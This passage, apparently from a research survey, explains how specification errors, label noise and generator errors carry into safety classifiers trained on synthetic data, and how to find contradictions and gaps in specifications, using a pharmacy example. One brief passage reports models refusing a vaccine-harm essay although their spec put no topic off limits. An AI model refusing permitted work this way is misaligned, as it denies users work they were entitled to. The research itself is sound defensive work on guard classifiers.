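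The label is always correct for the record, so the remaining risk is in the text written from it, which the design checks in two ways. First, a classifier trained on one set of templates has to recognise the type of act in all the others, and the team rewrites any template that reads as a different act. Second, a classifier given only superficial features, such as length or whether a certain phrase appears, must not be able to predict the label. If it could, the real model might learn the same shortcut.

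Two other precautions keep the model from relying on memory. The team split the themes, templates and phrases into four separate groups, so wording used in training never appears in the tests. They also replaced 30% of the option names with meaningless codes, which forces the model to use the definitions instead of letting the names override them.

Labels computed by code can still be wrong. One of the model's tasks is to recognise communications that don't concern the institution. Simply changing the subject to something the institution never deals with could produce a false "not ours" label. If the record still names the institution as a party to the lawsuit, the case concerns it whatever the subject, and the model would learn from the error. Noticing such errors requires knowledge of the field. A language model helped draft the templates and phrases, and no legal expert had reviewed them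 when the paper appeared.

The other limitation is variety, since a template can produce thousands of correct examples that all sound alike. A language model would write more natural text from the same record, but it might leave out the fact that determined the label, which would bring back the main weakness of working label-first. For the pharmacy, starting from a record is probably still the best way to produce examples for Rule 1, because the deciding facts are few and easy to look for in the finished question. The rest of the specification, which includes questions about history, fiction and animals, is harder to represent in a record.

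### Covering the range of real inputs

The examples need to be varied as well as correctly labelled. Ten thousand correctly labelled questions from parents about paracetamol would do little to help the pharmacy's classifier handle questions about dogs.

Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, measured how variety in the training examples affects a classifier. They generated four kinds of bad answer, including toxic ones and ones that contradict a source document. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity to push its writing towards a concept. A single number sets the strength of the push, so they could increase it and see what else changed.

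Pushing harder generally produced more of the wanted behaviour but made the text less coherent and less varied. Repetitive text compresses to a smaller size, so the variety of a whole set was measured by how well it compresses. By this measure, variety fell as the push increased in seven of eight combinations of model and concept. Variety within individual answers fell much less, so a developer who reads only a few examples might not notice that the set as a whole has become repetitive.

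The team then replaced the bad answers in existing training sets with generated ones, trained a detector on each set and tested it on real examples. Only 41 of 136 configurations did better than prompting a model for bad answers. Across the main experiments, detectors tended to be worse when a larger share of the generated text showed the wanted behaviour. A combined score for success, coherence and variety predicted detector quality more consistently, but the correlations were moderate at best and based on only 28 trained detectors for each concept.

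Coherence and variety fell together, so some of the damage that seems to come from lost variety may come from garbled text. For unfaithful answers, coherence alone predicted the detector's performance better than the combined score did. Even so, the result is a reason not to choose a generator by how often it hits the target, because the one with the best hit rate may rely on one easy way of hitting it.

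BARRED offers more direct evidence that range matters. Mazza and Levi varied how many dimension values the generator could draw on and repeated each setting five times. Accuracy and the share of test examples that resembled at least one value both rose quickly with the first values and more slowly after that. A moderate number of well-chosen values seems to produce most of the gain in accuracy.

Just adding more examples is less reliable. Sharma and colleagues got better classifiers from more data, but Ilin and colleagues had mixed results when they augmented public data sets. On ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to a chatbot, F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.59 with the first 100,000 additional examples, then fell to 0.55 with a million. On WildGuard, another test, F1 fell from 0.83 to 0.78 with the first 100,000, then rose to 0.86 with a million. Extra data may have helped Sharma's team more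 steadily because they worked in one narrow field and their test questions came from that field.

Ilin and colleagues raised F1 on ToxicChat from 0.55 to 0.77 by keeping only the synthetic examples that were similar enough to real ones, based on a numerical summary of each example's meaning. This filter reduces variety by removing the most unusual examples, but variety is useful only where real inputs vary. A generator can produce many strange questions that no customer would ask, and these make a data set more diverse without improving the classifier.

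The filter needs real examples to compare against, and a team that starts with only a specification has none. The pharmacy could begin with a few hundred questions from its chat logs. These are too few to train on but enough to show how customers' questions differ: who will take the medicine, that person's age, what else they have taken, and whether the customer mentions any of this without being asked.

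## How an error in the specification becomes an error in the classifier

Even if the pharmacy's generator always followed its instructions and its labeller applied the specification exactly as worded, the classifier would still be wrong wherever that wording gives a different label from the one intended. The type of fault in the specification determines which labels are wrong and whether anyone could notice.

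### Five faults and the labels they produce

A wrong rule gives a definite label that the pharmacists would reject. The pharmacy's revised specification allows dose questions that the attached table answers. Suppose the table still lists a children's dose for a cough medicine that the current leaflet restricts to adults. Every question about giving that medicine to a child now gets the label "allow". The labels agree with each other and with the specification, so checking them against the specification doesn't reveal the error.

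A rule that is too broad still gives the right label for most of what it covers. The original R1 flagged any dose for a particular person, which was right for most patients but wrong for the historical question about Freud. If the generator produces historical questions, they enter the data wrongly labeled "flag". If it produces none, the data set contains no wrong labels, but the classifier is still trained on thousands of flagged questions about how much of a drug somebody should have. It will probably flag the question about Freud too, even though a person who read every training example would find no mistake.

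When two rules contradict each other, an example's label depends on which rule the generator followed. Two almost identical questions from parents can get opposite labels, and anyone who sorts the data by similarity could find them. That evidence disappears if one labeller relabels the finished set, always preferring R1. The chemical-weapons constitution published by Sharma and colleagues has a possible overlap. Its harmful half includes "data on how to access chemical laboratories", and its harmless half includes "accessing a college laboratory". A student who asks how to get into the university's chemistry lab at the weekend arguably fits both. The overlap may be deliberate, to teach the classifier the difference.

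Ambiguous wording in the specification can produce several patterns in the labels. If two people label the question about "a boy of six who weighs 20 kilos", they may disagree, and the team can see that. If a single model does the labeling and always interprets the wording the same way, there is no disagreement to find. If the model's interpretation changes from one example to the next, the result looks like random noise.

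A gap in the specification may leave the cases it omits without labels. A label-first generator works through the rules, and since neither R1 nor R2 mentions animals, it may never write a question about a dog. The classifier will still score questions about dogs, based on whichever training examples they resemble. If a text-first pipeline finds dog questions in the chat logs, their labels will depend on the labeller's own training, and neither pipeline will report an error.

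### Why random errors mostly wash out

Let η(x) be the probability that the correct label for an input x is "flag". It is close to 0 or 1 when the question is clear-cut and in between when careful pharmacists disagree. A classifier makes the fewest mistakes if it flags x whenever η(x) is above 0.5.

Now suppose that every label has the same probability ρ of flipping, whatever the input. This is called symmetric noise. An example can end up with the label "flag" in two ways: its correct label was "flag" and didn't flip, or its correct label was "allow" and did. The probability of seeing "flag" in the noisy data is therefore:

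η̃(x) = (1 − ρ)η(x) + ρ(1 − η(x)) = (1 − 2ρ)η(x) + ρ

Subtracting 0.5 from both sides gives:

η̃(x) − 0.5 = (1 − 2ρ)(η(x) − 0.5)

As long as ρ is below 0.5, the factor (1 − 2ρ) is positive, so the noisy probability stays on the same side of 0.5 as the true one. With η = 0.9 and ρ = 0.2, the noisy probability is 0.74, and "flag" is still the right answer. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves more generally that if the noise never changes which class is most likely for any input, the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best one for the clean labels.

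Random noise still causes problems. In the example, the score's distance from 0.5 shrinks from 0.4 to 0.24, so a learner needs roughly 2.8 times as many examples to be equally sure which side of 0.5 the score is on. The guarantee also applies only to a threshold of 0.5. A guard with its threshold at 0.8 would flag a question that scores 0.9 but miss it if noise lowered the score to 0.74. To get the same behaviour from the noisy data, the developers would have to lower the threshold to 0.68, which requires knowing ρ.

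Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, tested this on a small model that chooses between named options, such as which department should handle a support ticket. They corrupted some of the labels on 2,818 training examples and left the test labels unchanged. With no added errors, the model got 86.9% of the test items right. Flipping 10% of the training labels at random had no detectable effect, but flipping 20% lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points and flipping 40% lowered it by 8.7. In every run with flipped labels, the model's average confidence was below its accuracy, as the formula predicts.

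Errors that affect one class more than the other are more dangerous, even if they are otherwise random. Suppose 30% of the "flag" labels turn into "allow" and none go the other way. A question with η = 0.6 then has a 0.42 probability of being labelled "flag", so the learner allows it. The team could correct for this if it knew the error rates, but *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves that a learner generally can't identify the best classifier from the labels alone when the rates are unknown. The exception is a problem with two equally common classes.

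### Why a wrong rule doesn't wash out

Let A be the set of inputs that a wrong rule covers, such as all questions about giving the cough medicine to a child. If the rule flips every label in A, then η̃(x) = 1 − η(x) inside A. A classifier that fits these labels perfectly is wrong on all of A, so its error rate on real traffic is the share of customers' questions that fall in A. More training examples don't reduce this error and only increase the classifier's confidence in the wrong answers.

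The overall accuracy of the labels can therefore be misleading. In a set of 10,000 examples, symmetric noise at 20% produces about 2,000 wrong labels, and a good learner with enough data can recover from them. A wrong rule that covers 200 examples leaves 98% of the labels correct, but the classifier gives the wrong answer to every customer who asks that kind of question.

Let ρ₊(x) be the probability that a true "flag" at x becomes "allow", and ρ₋(x) the probability of the reverse. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) states that learning from the noisy labels requires ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x) to be below 1 at every x, so being right on average isn't enough. If the labeller always answers "allow" inside A, then ρ₊ is 1 and ρ₋ is 0 there, so the sum is exactly 1 and the label gives no information about the true class.

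*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulates a drug study in which one labeller flips 15% of all labels at random. Another is highly accurate overall but misses 3% of the positive cases among treated patients and 30% among untreated ones. If each group had 1,000 positive cases, the second labeller would record 970 among treated patients and 700 among untreated ones, and the treatment would seem to have an effect that it doesn't have. The first labeller would not create a false difference, because it makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups.

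Khan and Misri also tried errors between these extremes. They again replaced 20% of the labels, but always with the option the model most easily confused with the right one. This reduced performance by 7.4 points, more than twice as much as random errors at the same rate. Most labels for each option were still correct, so in theory a learner with unlimited data should recover on clear-cut questions. But with a few thousand examples, errors in a consistent direction are much harder to average out than random ones.

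Khan and Misri did only one run of each kind and didn't test errors that always went to the same, randomly chosen option, so the damage could come from the repetition or from the confusability. They also chose the confusable options using the test items, which may exaggerate the difference. Still, their data suggest that real labelling errors are often repetitive. A second model from another family disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels. In 16 of its 33 disagreements on multiple-choice questions, it picked the option that the experiment had used as the confusable one. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites a 2022 study that similarly found that the language model BERT performed well with artificial label noise but substantially worse with realistic errors that depended on the input.

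### A contradiction settled by counting

Suppose the pharmacy generates 10,000 examples from the original two rules, and 400 of them are questions like the parent's, which fall under both rules. The generator wrote 300 of these from R1, so they are labeled "flag", and the other 100 from R2, so they are labeled "allow".

If the wording doesn't distinguish the two groups, the classifier has to give all 400 examples the same score p. The training loss is then −300 log p − 100 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 300/400 = 0.75. The guard therefore turns away every parent if the threshold is 0.5 and answers all of them if it is 0.8.

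The pharmacists never chose between these outcomes. The score depended on how many examples the generator happened to write for each rule, and the threshold may have come from a limit on false positives that somebody set with other questions in mind. If the team had asked for 500 more of these questions from R2, the score would have been 300/900, or 0.33, and parents would get answers at either threshold.

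Making ten augmented copies of every example doesn't help, because 3,000 of the 4,000 copies are labeled "flag" and the score stays at 0.75. Uneven augmentation does change the score, but for no good reason. If the team adds ten jailbreak-style rewrites of each flagged question and none of the allowed ones, the training set has 3,300 "flag" examples and 100 "allow" examples. If the classifier still can't tell the two groups apart, the score rises to 0.97, and the guard flags parents at both thresholds.

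The contradiction is also easy to overlook in the accuracy figures. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier disagrees with 100 of the 10,000 labels, so its accuracy is at most 99%. A developer would probably attribute the missing 1% to ordinary noise. At a threshold of 0.8, it disagrees with 300 labels, so a team that chose the threshold for accuracy would prefer 0.5 and resolve the contradiction in favour of R1 without knowing it existed.

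The two groups might also differ in wording. The generator might name the child when it works from R1, to make the person seem like a specific individual, and mention the leaflet when it works from R2. The classifier could then reach 100% accuracy on the 400 labels by learning these differences, and whether a parent got an answer would depend on whether she mentioned the leaflet.

### When the data can't reveal the error

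Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) prove in *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection* that, for kinds of input the real data don't cover, the training data can't show which labels to distrust. They model each synthetic label as the true value plus a systematic error plus random noise.

Suppose 90% of the generated questions about dogs have the label "flag". The pharmacists might also flag 90% of them, in which case the labeller has no systematic error, or they might flag only 10%, in which case the labeller's rate is 80 percentage points too high. The labels would be the same in both cases, so without real dog questions that have trustworthy labels, the data can't show which is true. Another 10,000 generated questions would give a more precise estimate of the labeller's flag rate but wouldn't show whether that rate is right.

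In the mathematical version, the rows of the matrix Xₛ describe the synthetic inputs, θ holds the true weights of the features, and d is the systematic error. Apart from random noise, the synthetic labels are Xₛθ + d. Let v be a combination of features that never varies in the real data, so that Xᵣv = 0 for the matrix Xᵣ of real inputs. For any number c, replace θ with θ + cv and d with d − cXₛv. The synthetic labels become:

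Xₛ(θ + cv) + d − cXₛv = Xₛθ + d

They haven't changed, and neither have the real ones, because Xᵣv is zero. The data therefore can't distinguish the truth from the error along v. The model is linear, but the idea applies more widely because only the sum of the truth and the error is ever observed. Ba and colleagues' remedy is to add labelled real examples of the missing kind.

A few real examples may not be enough if the synthetic ones swamp them. Ba and colleagues split the expected error into a bias from systematic mistakes and a variance from random noise. In the simplest case, a learner estimates one number by averaging n real labels with m synthetic ones that share an error δ. If each label has noise variance σ², then:

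expected squared error = (mδ / (n + m))² + σ² / (n + m)

With δ = 0.2 and σ² = 0.25, 50 real labels alone give an expected squared error of 0.005. Adding 1,000 synthetic labels nearly eliminates the second term but raises the total to about 0.037. As m grows, the total approaches δ², or 0.04.

Ba and colleagues found the same pattern with real images labeled by models of varying reliability. The less reliable the labels, the fewer images were worth adding. A selection rule based only on the images, not their labels, selected all of them.

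They also tested using trusted data to choose useful training examples. They picked 128 examples from a pool of synthetic solutions to maths problems, and only 65% of the solutions in the pool had passed verification. Choosing for variety alone gave an accuracy of 85.2%. When they also used 512 real problems with known answers to predict whether each solution would help, accuracy rose to 87.3%.

### Classifiers trained on model-written labels

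Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, measured what happens when a small classifier learns from a language model's labels. They took four existing data sets, hid the original labels, and had two versions of the Qwen2.5 model write new ones after seeing three examples. One version had 3 billion parameters and the other 7 billion. They then trained the same small classifier, RoBERTa, on each set of labels and compared its accuracy:

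| Data set | Original labels | 3B model's labels | 7B model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.8% | 93.3% | 93.0% |
| Product categories | 96.3% | 66.1% | 92.7% |
| Political manifestos | 83.6% | 66.0% | 71.5% |
| Hate speech and offensive language | 91.1% | 86.9% | 83.9% |

Model-written labels worked almost as well as the original labels for film reviews, which only need to be sorted into praise and criticism. The gap was much wider for political positions, and on hate speech the larger labeller led to a worse classifier than the smaller one did. Lu and Smith examined the errors and found that both the labellers and the classifiers trained on their labels did worst on the rarer classes.

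The classifiers also became less consistent. On the manifestos, five training runs with the original labels all agreed on 82% of the texts. With the 7B model's labels, all five runs agreed on only 30%, so a text's classification could depend on the random seed.

More data brought smaller gains with model-written labels than with the originals. Lu and Smith explain this with an approximate formula in which P is the true distribution of labels, Pₛ the labeller's distribution, and P̂ what the classifier learns:

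error ≈ KL(P ‖ Pₛ) + E[KL(Pₛ ‖ P̂)]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term is how far the labeller is from the truth, and the second is how far the classifier is from the labeller. Adding labelled examples shrinks only the second term.

They tried two repairs. First they replaced the labels the 7B model was least certain about with the original human labels. This barely changed accuracy on the film reviews and lowered it slightly on the other three data sets. Then they asked the model several times with different examples in the prompt, and restored the original label wherever its answer changed. This raised accuracy on the manifestos from 71.5% to 81.6%, although some of the improvement must come from the human labels themselves.

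Both repairs rely on signs of uncertainty in the labeller's output, which a clearly worded but wrong rule would not produce. The labeller would find the cough medicine in the outdated table and answer "allow" with high confidence every time, whichever examples were in the prompt.

### Errors that the generator adds

Generated text also adds its own errors. Data from Sharma and colleagues' automated attack generator improved the classifiers in the early prototype, but the team left the generator out of the later chemical-weapons system because of the noisy "benign" examples mentioned earlier.

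Sharma and colleagues don't give figures or say exactly what was wrong with the examples. The generator may have made an error by writing forbidden questions under a benign label, or the constitution may have been unclear about which questions were forbidden. For instance, it permits "very basic or vague information about chemical weapons" without specifying where basic information ends. The two systems had different constitutions, which could be why the same method worked for one and not the other.

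Examples near the boundary seem to be usable if something checks that they are still on the right side. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from Astroware AI, describes a classifier for users' messages that also learned from a written constitution. Almost half of its 1.26 million examples are harmless but written to resemble forbidden requests. The pipeline rejects or rewrites any that end up giving dangerous instructions. The smaller of the two models scored higher on average than open guard models up to 30 times its size.

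An early version of HaloGuard shows that a classifier can learn a systematic error from correct labels. The developers translated the harmful examples into other languages but left the harmless ones in English. Text in a non-Latin script was therefore always harmful in the training data, and the classifier learned to treat the script as a sign of harm. It classified the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as unsafe with near certainty. The error did not come from the constitution, so rereading the constitution would not have revealed it. Translating the harmless examples as well fixed the problem.

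### Which errors the studies test

These studies cover different sources of error, and none deliberately puts an error into a specification and traces it to the classifier.

| Study | What was wrong with the training data | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and Smith | A model mislabelled real texts | Labeller |
| Khan and Misri | The researchers replaced correct labels | Artificial |
| Ba and colleagues | Wrong labels on real inputs, wrong solutions to maths problems | Artificial, labeller and generator |
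| *HaloGuard 1.0* | Only harmful examples appeared in other languages | Generation process |
| Sharma and colleagues | "Benign" examples too close to forbidden ones | Generator or constitution |

The evidence is still highly relevant to specification errors, because a classifier learns only from texts and labels. If every question about the cough medicine is labelled "allow", training has the same effect whether the cause was an outdated table or a labeller's misreading. The studies do not establish how a fault in the document affects the labels.

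Better models will probably affect the two kinds of error differently. Lu and Smith expect their warning to matter less as labellers improve, and today's models are far better than the ones they tested. But a labeller that follows instructions more faithfully will do so even when a rule is wrong. It might sometimes depart from the wording, for instance by allowing the question about Freud because flagging it is plainly silly. The label would then be closer to what the pharmacists intended, but the specification would no longer explain what the classifier does.

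Telling the sources apart matters because a labeller error requires a better labeller or prompt, while a specification error requires an edit to the specification. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) uses a small test with human annotators to estimate how much of the error comes from ambiguity in the task and how much from the labelling model. It treats the ambiguity as largely unavoidable, which is too pessimistic for a specification, because developers can reword it. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a simpler sign. If the harmless examples for one topic keep turning into dangerous instructions, the developers suspect the constitution or the generation prompt and don't just delete the bad examples.

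### Whether a student copies or corrects its teacher

A classifier doesn't always reproduce its labeller's mistakes. In 2023, researchers fine-tuned a strong model using only the labels of a much weaker one. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reports that a student at the level of GPT-4, taught by a model at the level of GPT-2, closed a substantial part of the performance gap between them. This became known as weak-to-strong generalization. Perhaps a capable classifier could likewise overcome errors in its specification.

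Later explanations of the improvement are less encouraging. Some attribute it to the student's greater capacity, and others to training that stops early or otherwise discourages an exact fit, so that the student never fully absorbs the teacher's errors. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) builds on the finding that a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. In one of its examples, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in both of two situations. The student's error is 6 when the teachers' largest mistakes follow a pattern it can express, and 3 when they don't. The paper's proofs are for linear learners, which are much simpler than fine-tuned language models.

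The student classifier can probably learn an error in the specification. A wrong rule such as "Allow children's doses of this cough medicine" is a simple pattern, which a language model can learn as easily as a correct rule. A labeller's occasional slips are harder to learn because they follow no such pattern. A capable classifier should therefore be better at correcting for a labeller's slips than for a wrong rule.

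The classifier might know from its earlier training that a question about Freud is harmless, but if it overrode labels that conflicted with its beliefs, it would override some correct labels too. The chemical-weapons constitution treats planning an assassination as harmless by design, so a classifier that labelled it harmful would be breaking the policy. Many policy questions, such as whether to answer a dog's owner, also have no correct answer beyond what the pharmacists would decide.

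Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that the strong student often ended up less accurate than its weak teachers when the inputs changed. A classifier trained on generated questions and then used on real customers' questions faces this kind of change, whose size depends on the generator.

Using several teachers helps if they make different mistakes. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), five models trained with different random seeds averaged only 31% accuracy on a set of hard multiplications. Keeping only answers that at least four of them agreed on gave a training set that was 93.3% correct. Li and Cai show that disagreements between teachers carry no information about an error they all share. If the pharmacy ran five labellers with the same outdated table, all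 five would allow the cough medicine.

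## Checking the specification for contradictions and gaps

Many faults in a specification can be found before anyone generates data from it, when fixing them takes an edit instead of a new data set. The pharmacy can test whether two wordings of its rules give the same labels, whether different models apply the rules alike, whether any two rules contradict each other, and whether the rules fail to cover some kind of question. A clear but wrong rule, such as one that relies on an outdated table, is much harder to catch with these tests.

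### Labelling the same texts under two wordings

If a rule is clear, rephrasing it shouldn't change any labels. Chakrabarti and colleagues built Binocular Labeling on this idea when they wrote the policies for CoPE. It works as follows:

1. People write a policy. A language model rewrites it in words that are as different as possible, while keeping the meaning, format and length. People then tidy up any obscure phrases in the rewording.
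2. An AI tool labels a collection of texts under the rewording, then labels the same texts under the original.
3. The team sets aside every text that got the same label twice. People review only the mismatches and keep whichever label is more faithful to the original policy.
4. The team revises the original, drawing on the mismatches and the tool's explanations of its labels.
5. A model rewords the revised policy, and the process repeats until the F1 between the two sets of labels is above 0.9.

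Suppose the pharmacy tries this on questions from its chat logs. Both wordings flag 200 of the questions, the original alone flags another 20, and the rewording alone flags another 25. With the original as the reference, precision is 200/225, or 0.889, and recall is 200/220, or 0.909. Then:

F1 = (2 × 200) / (2 × 200 + 20 + 25) = 0.899

The pharmacists review the 45 mismatches, revise the rules and run another round. With one fewer mismatch, the F1 would have been 0.901 and they would have stopped, so 0.9 is a convenient stopping point rather than a natural boundary between clear and unclear policies. Chakrabarti and colleagues still corrected the remaining discrepancies by hand after the last round.

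One of the 45 might be "Her fever came back when the medicine wore off. How much should I give her?" This parent only implies that the child has already had a dose. Rule 1 doesn't apply if the question "mentions" an earlier dose, but the rewording might require the question to "state" it. The mismatch shows the pharmacists that their rule is unclear about implied doses, which they might never have noticed by rereading it.

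Comparing the labels from two wordings of a rule doesn't reveal an error that both wordings share. Suppose 60 of the questions are about giving a child the cough medicine in the outdated table. The rewording has to keep the meaning, so it relies on the same table, and the tool allows all 60 questions under both wordings. Because the labels match, none of these questions reaches the pharmacists. If the two wordings also agreed on everything else, the F1 would be 1 even though 60 labels were wrong.

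The same thing happens if the tool misreads both wordings in the same way or resolves a contradiction in favour of the same rule each time.

### Disagreement between models

Different models may interpret the same words differently, so comparing them gives a check that depends less on one model's tendencies. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) ran a very large test of this idea in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looking for faults in the documents that companies use to train their assistants. They drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had models write requests that forced an assistant to trade one value off against the other. One request was for a thrilling story about two 14-year-old shoplifters, with no moral lesson.

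Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 of these requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and the researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the twelve scores. Most of the models disagreed with one another on more than 70,000 requests.

The researchers then had three models judge whether answers from five OpenAI models followed the OpenAI Model Spec, the company's published document on how its models should behave. All five answers failed this check for 9.7% of the requests that divided the five models most, compared with 0.7% of those that divided them least. If five very different answers all break the rules, perhaps no answer could follow them. For instance, some requests sounded risky but could have come from a genuine researcher. Refusing them broke the instruction to assume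 the best intentions, but answering them broke a safety restriction.

The three judges also disagreed with each other. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers, and the Fleiss' kappa for all three, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.42. In one case, a user asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the assistant wrote one. OpenAI's o3 accepted the answer because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out established science made it inaccurate. The Model Spec didn't settle whether an omission counts as an inaccuracy.

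These disagreements are useful leads, but they are weaker evidence of faults in the document than the 9.7% suggests. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) points out that models can also differ because of their training or ability, and that nobody outside the company knows which version of the document shaped which model. Comparing models also misses any conflict that they all resolve the same way. In a possible example from Zhang and colleagues, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although no topic is off limits under the Model Spec.

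Testing a classifier's specification is simpler, because developers can give the specification to several models and compare their labels. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, did this at Cisco for harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. Six models labelled real ChatGPT conversations twice, first with a one-paragraph definition and then with a detailed specification (more than 300 lines for harassment). GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing content in 47.2 of every 1,000 conversations with the short definition, and in 1.5 with the long one. The largest reduction for any model was 57-fold.

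Part of this drop may come from the models flagging fewer conversations. Many of the long specification's additions are exclusions, such as hostility aimed at the AI, and two models that flag almost nothing will rarely disagree. Under the long version, as few as 16 conversations in the sample counted as harassment. An F1 score between the models would have been more informative, since it ignores the conversations that both allow.

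The more useful part of the method is using each disagreement to revise the specification. A model traces the disagreement to a section and drafts a change, a person accepts or rejects it, and the models label the same conversations again. At the end, the three strongest models still disagreed 191 times. Berlin and Swanda read a random sample of these cases and found that in most of them, each model had cited a real but different provision. For example, a rule about slurs conflicted with an exclusion for educational discussion.

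Some of the other cases depended on how suspicious a reader should be of the user. The specification used labels like "high" and "moderate" to try to settle this, but the models also interpreted those labels differently. Not every disagreement pointed to a fault in the specification, and some of the drafted changes misled the people reviewing them.

### Narrowing the range of reasonable readings

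In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) borrowed two remedies that courts have long used for ambiguous wording: telling judges how to interpret a law, and rewriting the law.

They measured ambiguity by having several "readers" decide whether an answer complies with a rule. If a share p of the readers decide that it does, their disagreement is the entropy:

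H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly. With twelve readers, one dissenter gives 0.41.

He et al. gave five models 56 rules from an early version of Claude's constitution, along with real conversations. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half the conversations. The models disagreed more than 85% of the time on one of the vaguest rules, that answers should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

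For the five most divisive rules, the researchers then told all five models to use the same method of interpretation, such as reading the rule narrowly by its words or broadly by its purpose. They tried twelve methods on 5,000 conversations. On every rule, the models disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they were given no method, though on some rules only a few of the methods reduced disagreement.

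The pharmacy can also use these instructions as a test. Under the original R1, a model that follows the words will flag the question about Freud's morphine, while a model that follows the purpose will probably allow it. Binocular Labeling would miss this problem because both wordings have the same literal meaning. A purposive reading departs from the wording, so it can sometimes expose a rule that is clear but wrong, if the model guesses the purpose correctly.

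To rewrite rules automatically, He and colleagues had one model draft ten revisions at a time and kept the version on which twelve simulated readers disagreed least. They also trained a model to write revisions, rewarding it for agreement among the readers and for staying close to the original text. Entropy fell sharply for all five rules they tried. One rule required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty. Its revision required only that answers not "promote or condone" them, and average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027.

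Most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but the change could matter. A soup recipe doesn't oppose torture, so readers can reasonably disagree about whether it complies with the original, but it clearly complies with the revision. A rewriting program can increase agreement just by making a rule less demanding. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgments may still differ from what the rule's writers intended, so the pharmacists should read every rewritten rule and decide whether it still matches their intent.

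### Comparing the rules in pairs

A developer can check for contradictions by comparing the rules two at a time. With n rules there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 1,225 for 50 rules. A specification with two classes needs fewer comparisons, because two rules can contradict each other only if one flags and the other allows. If 25 of the 50 rules flag and 25 allow, the developer has 625 pairs to compare.

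For each pair, a developer can ask a model to write a message that both rules cover but label differently, or to answer that no such message exists. The pharmacy's original specification has a single pair, and the parent's question about paracetamol is an obvious example. In the revised specification only Rule 3 flags, so there are three pairs to check, and two of them produce awkward questions:

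- **Rules 1 and 3.** "My dog weighs 20 kilos. How much paracetamol can I give him?" Rule 1 allows questions that the table answers by age or weight, and the table has a dose for 20 kilos. Rule 3 flags questions about animals, but Rule 1 comes first.
- **Rules 2 and 3.** "In my story, a mother gives her son paracetamol an hour after his last dose. How much could he safely have?" Rule 2 allows questions about fiction, although the answer would be just as useful to a real parent.

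Rules 3 and 4 can clash only if readers disagree about what counts as a dose question.

Strictly speaking, the two examples aren't contradictions, because the first rule that fits determines the label, and a check that took the order into account would pass them both. Ignoring the order is more useful here because it gives the pharmacists a list of questions whose labels depend only on the order of the rules. They probably never meant for the dog's owner to get through by adding a weight.

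Asking for an example of each contradiction also reduces false alarms. Xie and colleagues searched the OpenAI Model Spec for contradictions by splitting it into 405 rules, which would make more than 80,000 pairs. They sorted the rules by topic into 32 groups of 5 to 26 and had Claude Opus 5 check each group five times. They compared only rules of equal authority, since higher-authority rules already override lower ones. For every contradiction, the model had to describe a concrete situation, explain why no answer could satisfy both rules, and show that nothing in the surrounding text resolved the conflict.

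The model reported 13 contradictions, and two human reviewers confirmed five of them. In one, a developer asks only for a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", and a program will read the translation. One rule requires the assistant to translate without comment, and another requires it to point out false premises. When the researchers used the same groups but simply asked for contradictions, they got 221 reports, of which three were real. Giving the model the whole document in one prompt produced 16 reports, none of them real. The study can't show how many contradictions all the methods missed.

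Checks for contradictions often raise false alarms because an exception that reconciles two clauses may be in the next sentence. Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026, *CLASH*) planted 100 contradictions in a local government's personnel policies and had GPT-5.1 judge suspicious pairs of clauses. Shown only the two clauses, it found 81 of the contradictions and raised 29 false alarms. With five clauses of context on each side, it found 76 and raised 5 false alarms. The models they tested missed subtle contradictions more often than obvious ones, and planted contradictions may be easier to find than natural ones. But the method also found five real contradictions in the policies of a university and a US federal agency, including two university policies that required different forms for the same discrimination report.

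A labelling model may fail to report contradictions while it works, even if it can find them when asked to check. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) tested models on tax problems that contained contradictory information. The four most accurate models caught 75% to 83% of the contradictions when checking for them, but when solving the problems they declined to answer only 0% to 15% of the time and mostly produced a confident number. The contradictions were in the facts and not in the rules, but the result is a good reason to run a separate check before labelling starts.

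Deciding how two provisions relate can also be hard for experts. In *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment*, Chang, Ang and Sun (2026) asked whether later Chinese government directives continued, widened, narrowed or reversed earlier ones. Two trained experts agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.53, and the best model without special training agreed with the experts' labels at about 0.34. That task is broader than finding a contradiction, but the pharmacists will probably still disagree about some pairs of provisions.

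### Translating rules into logic

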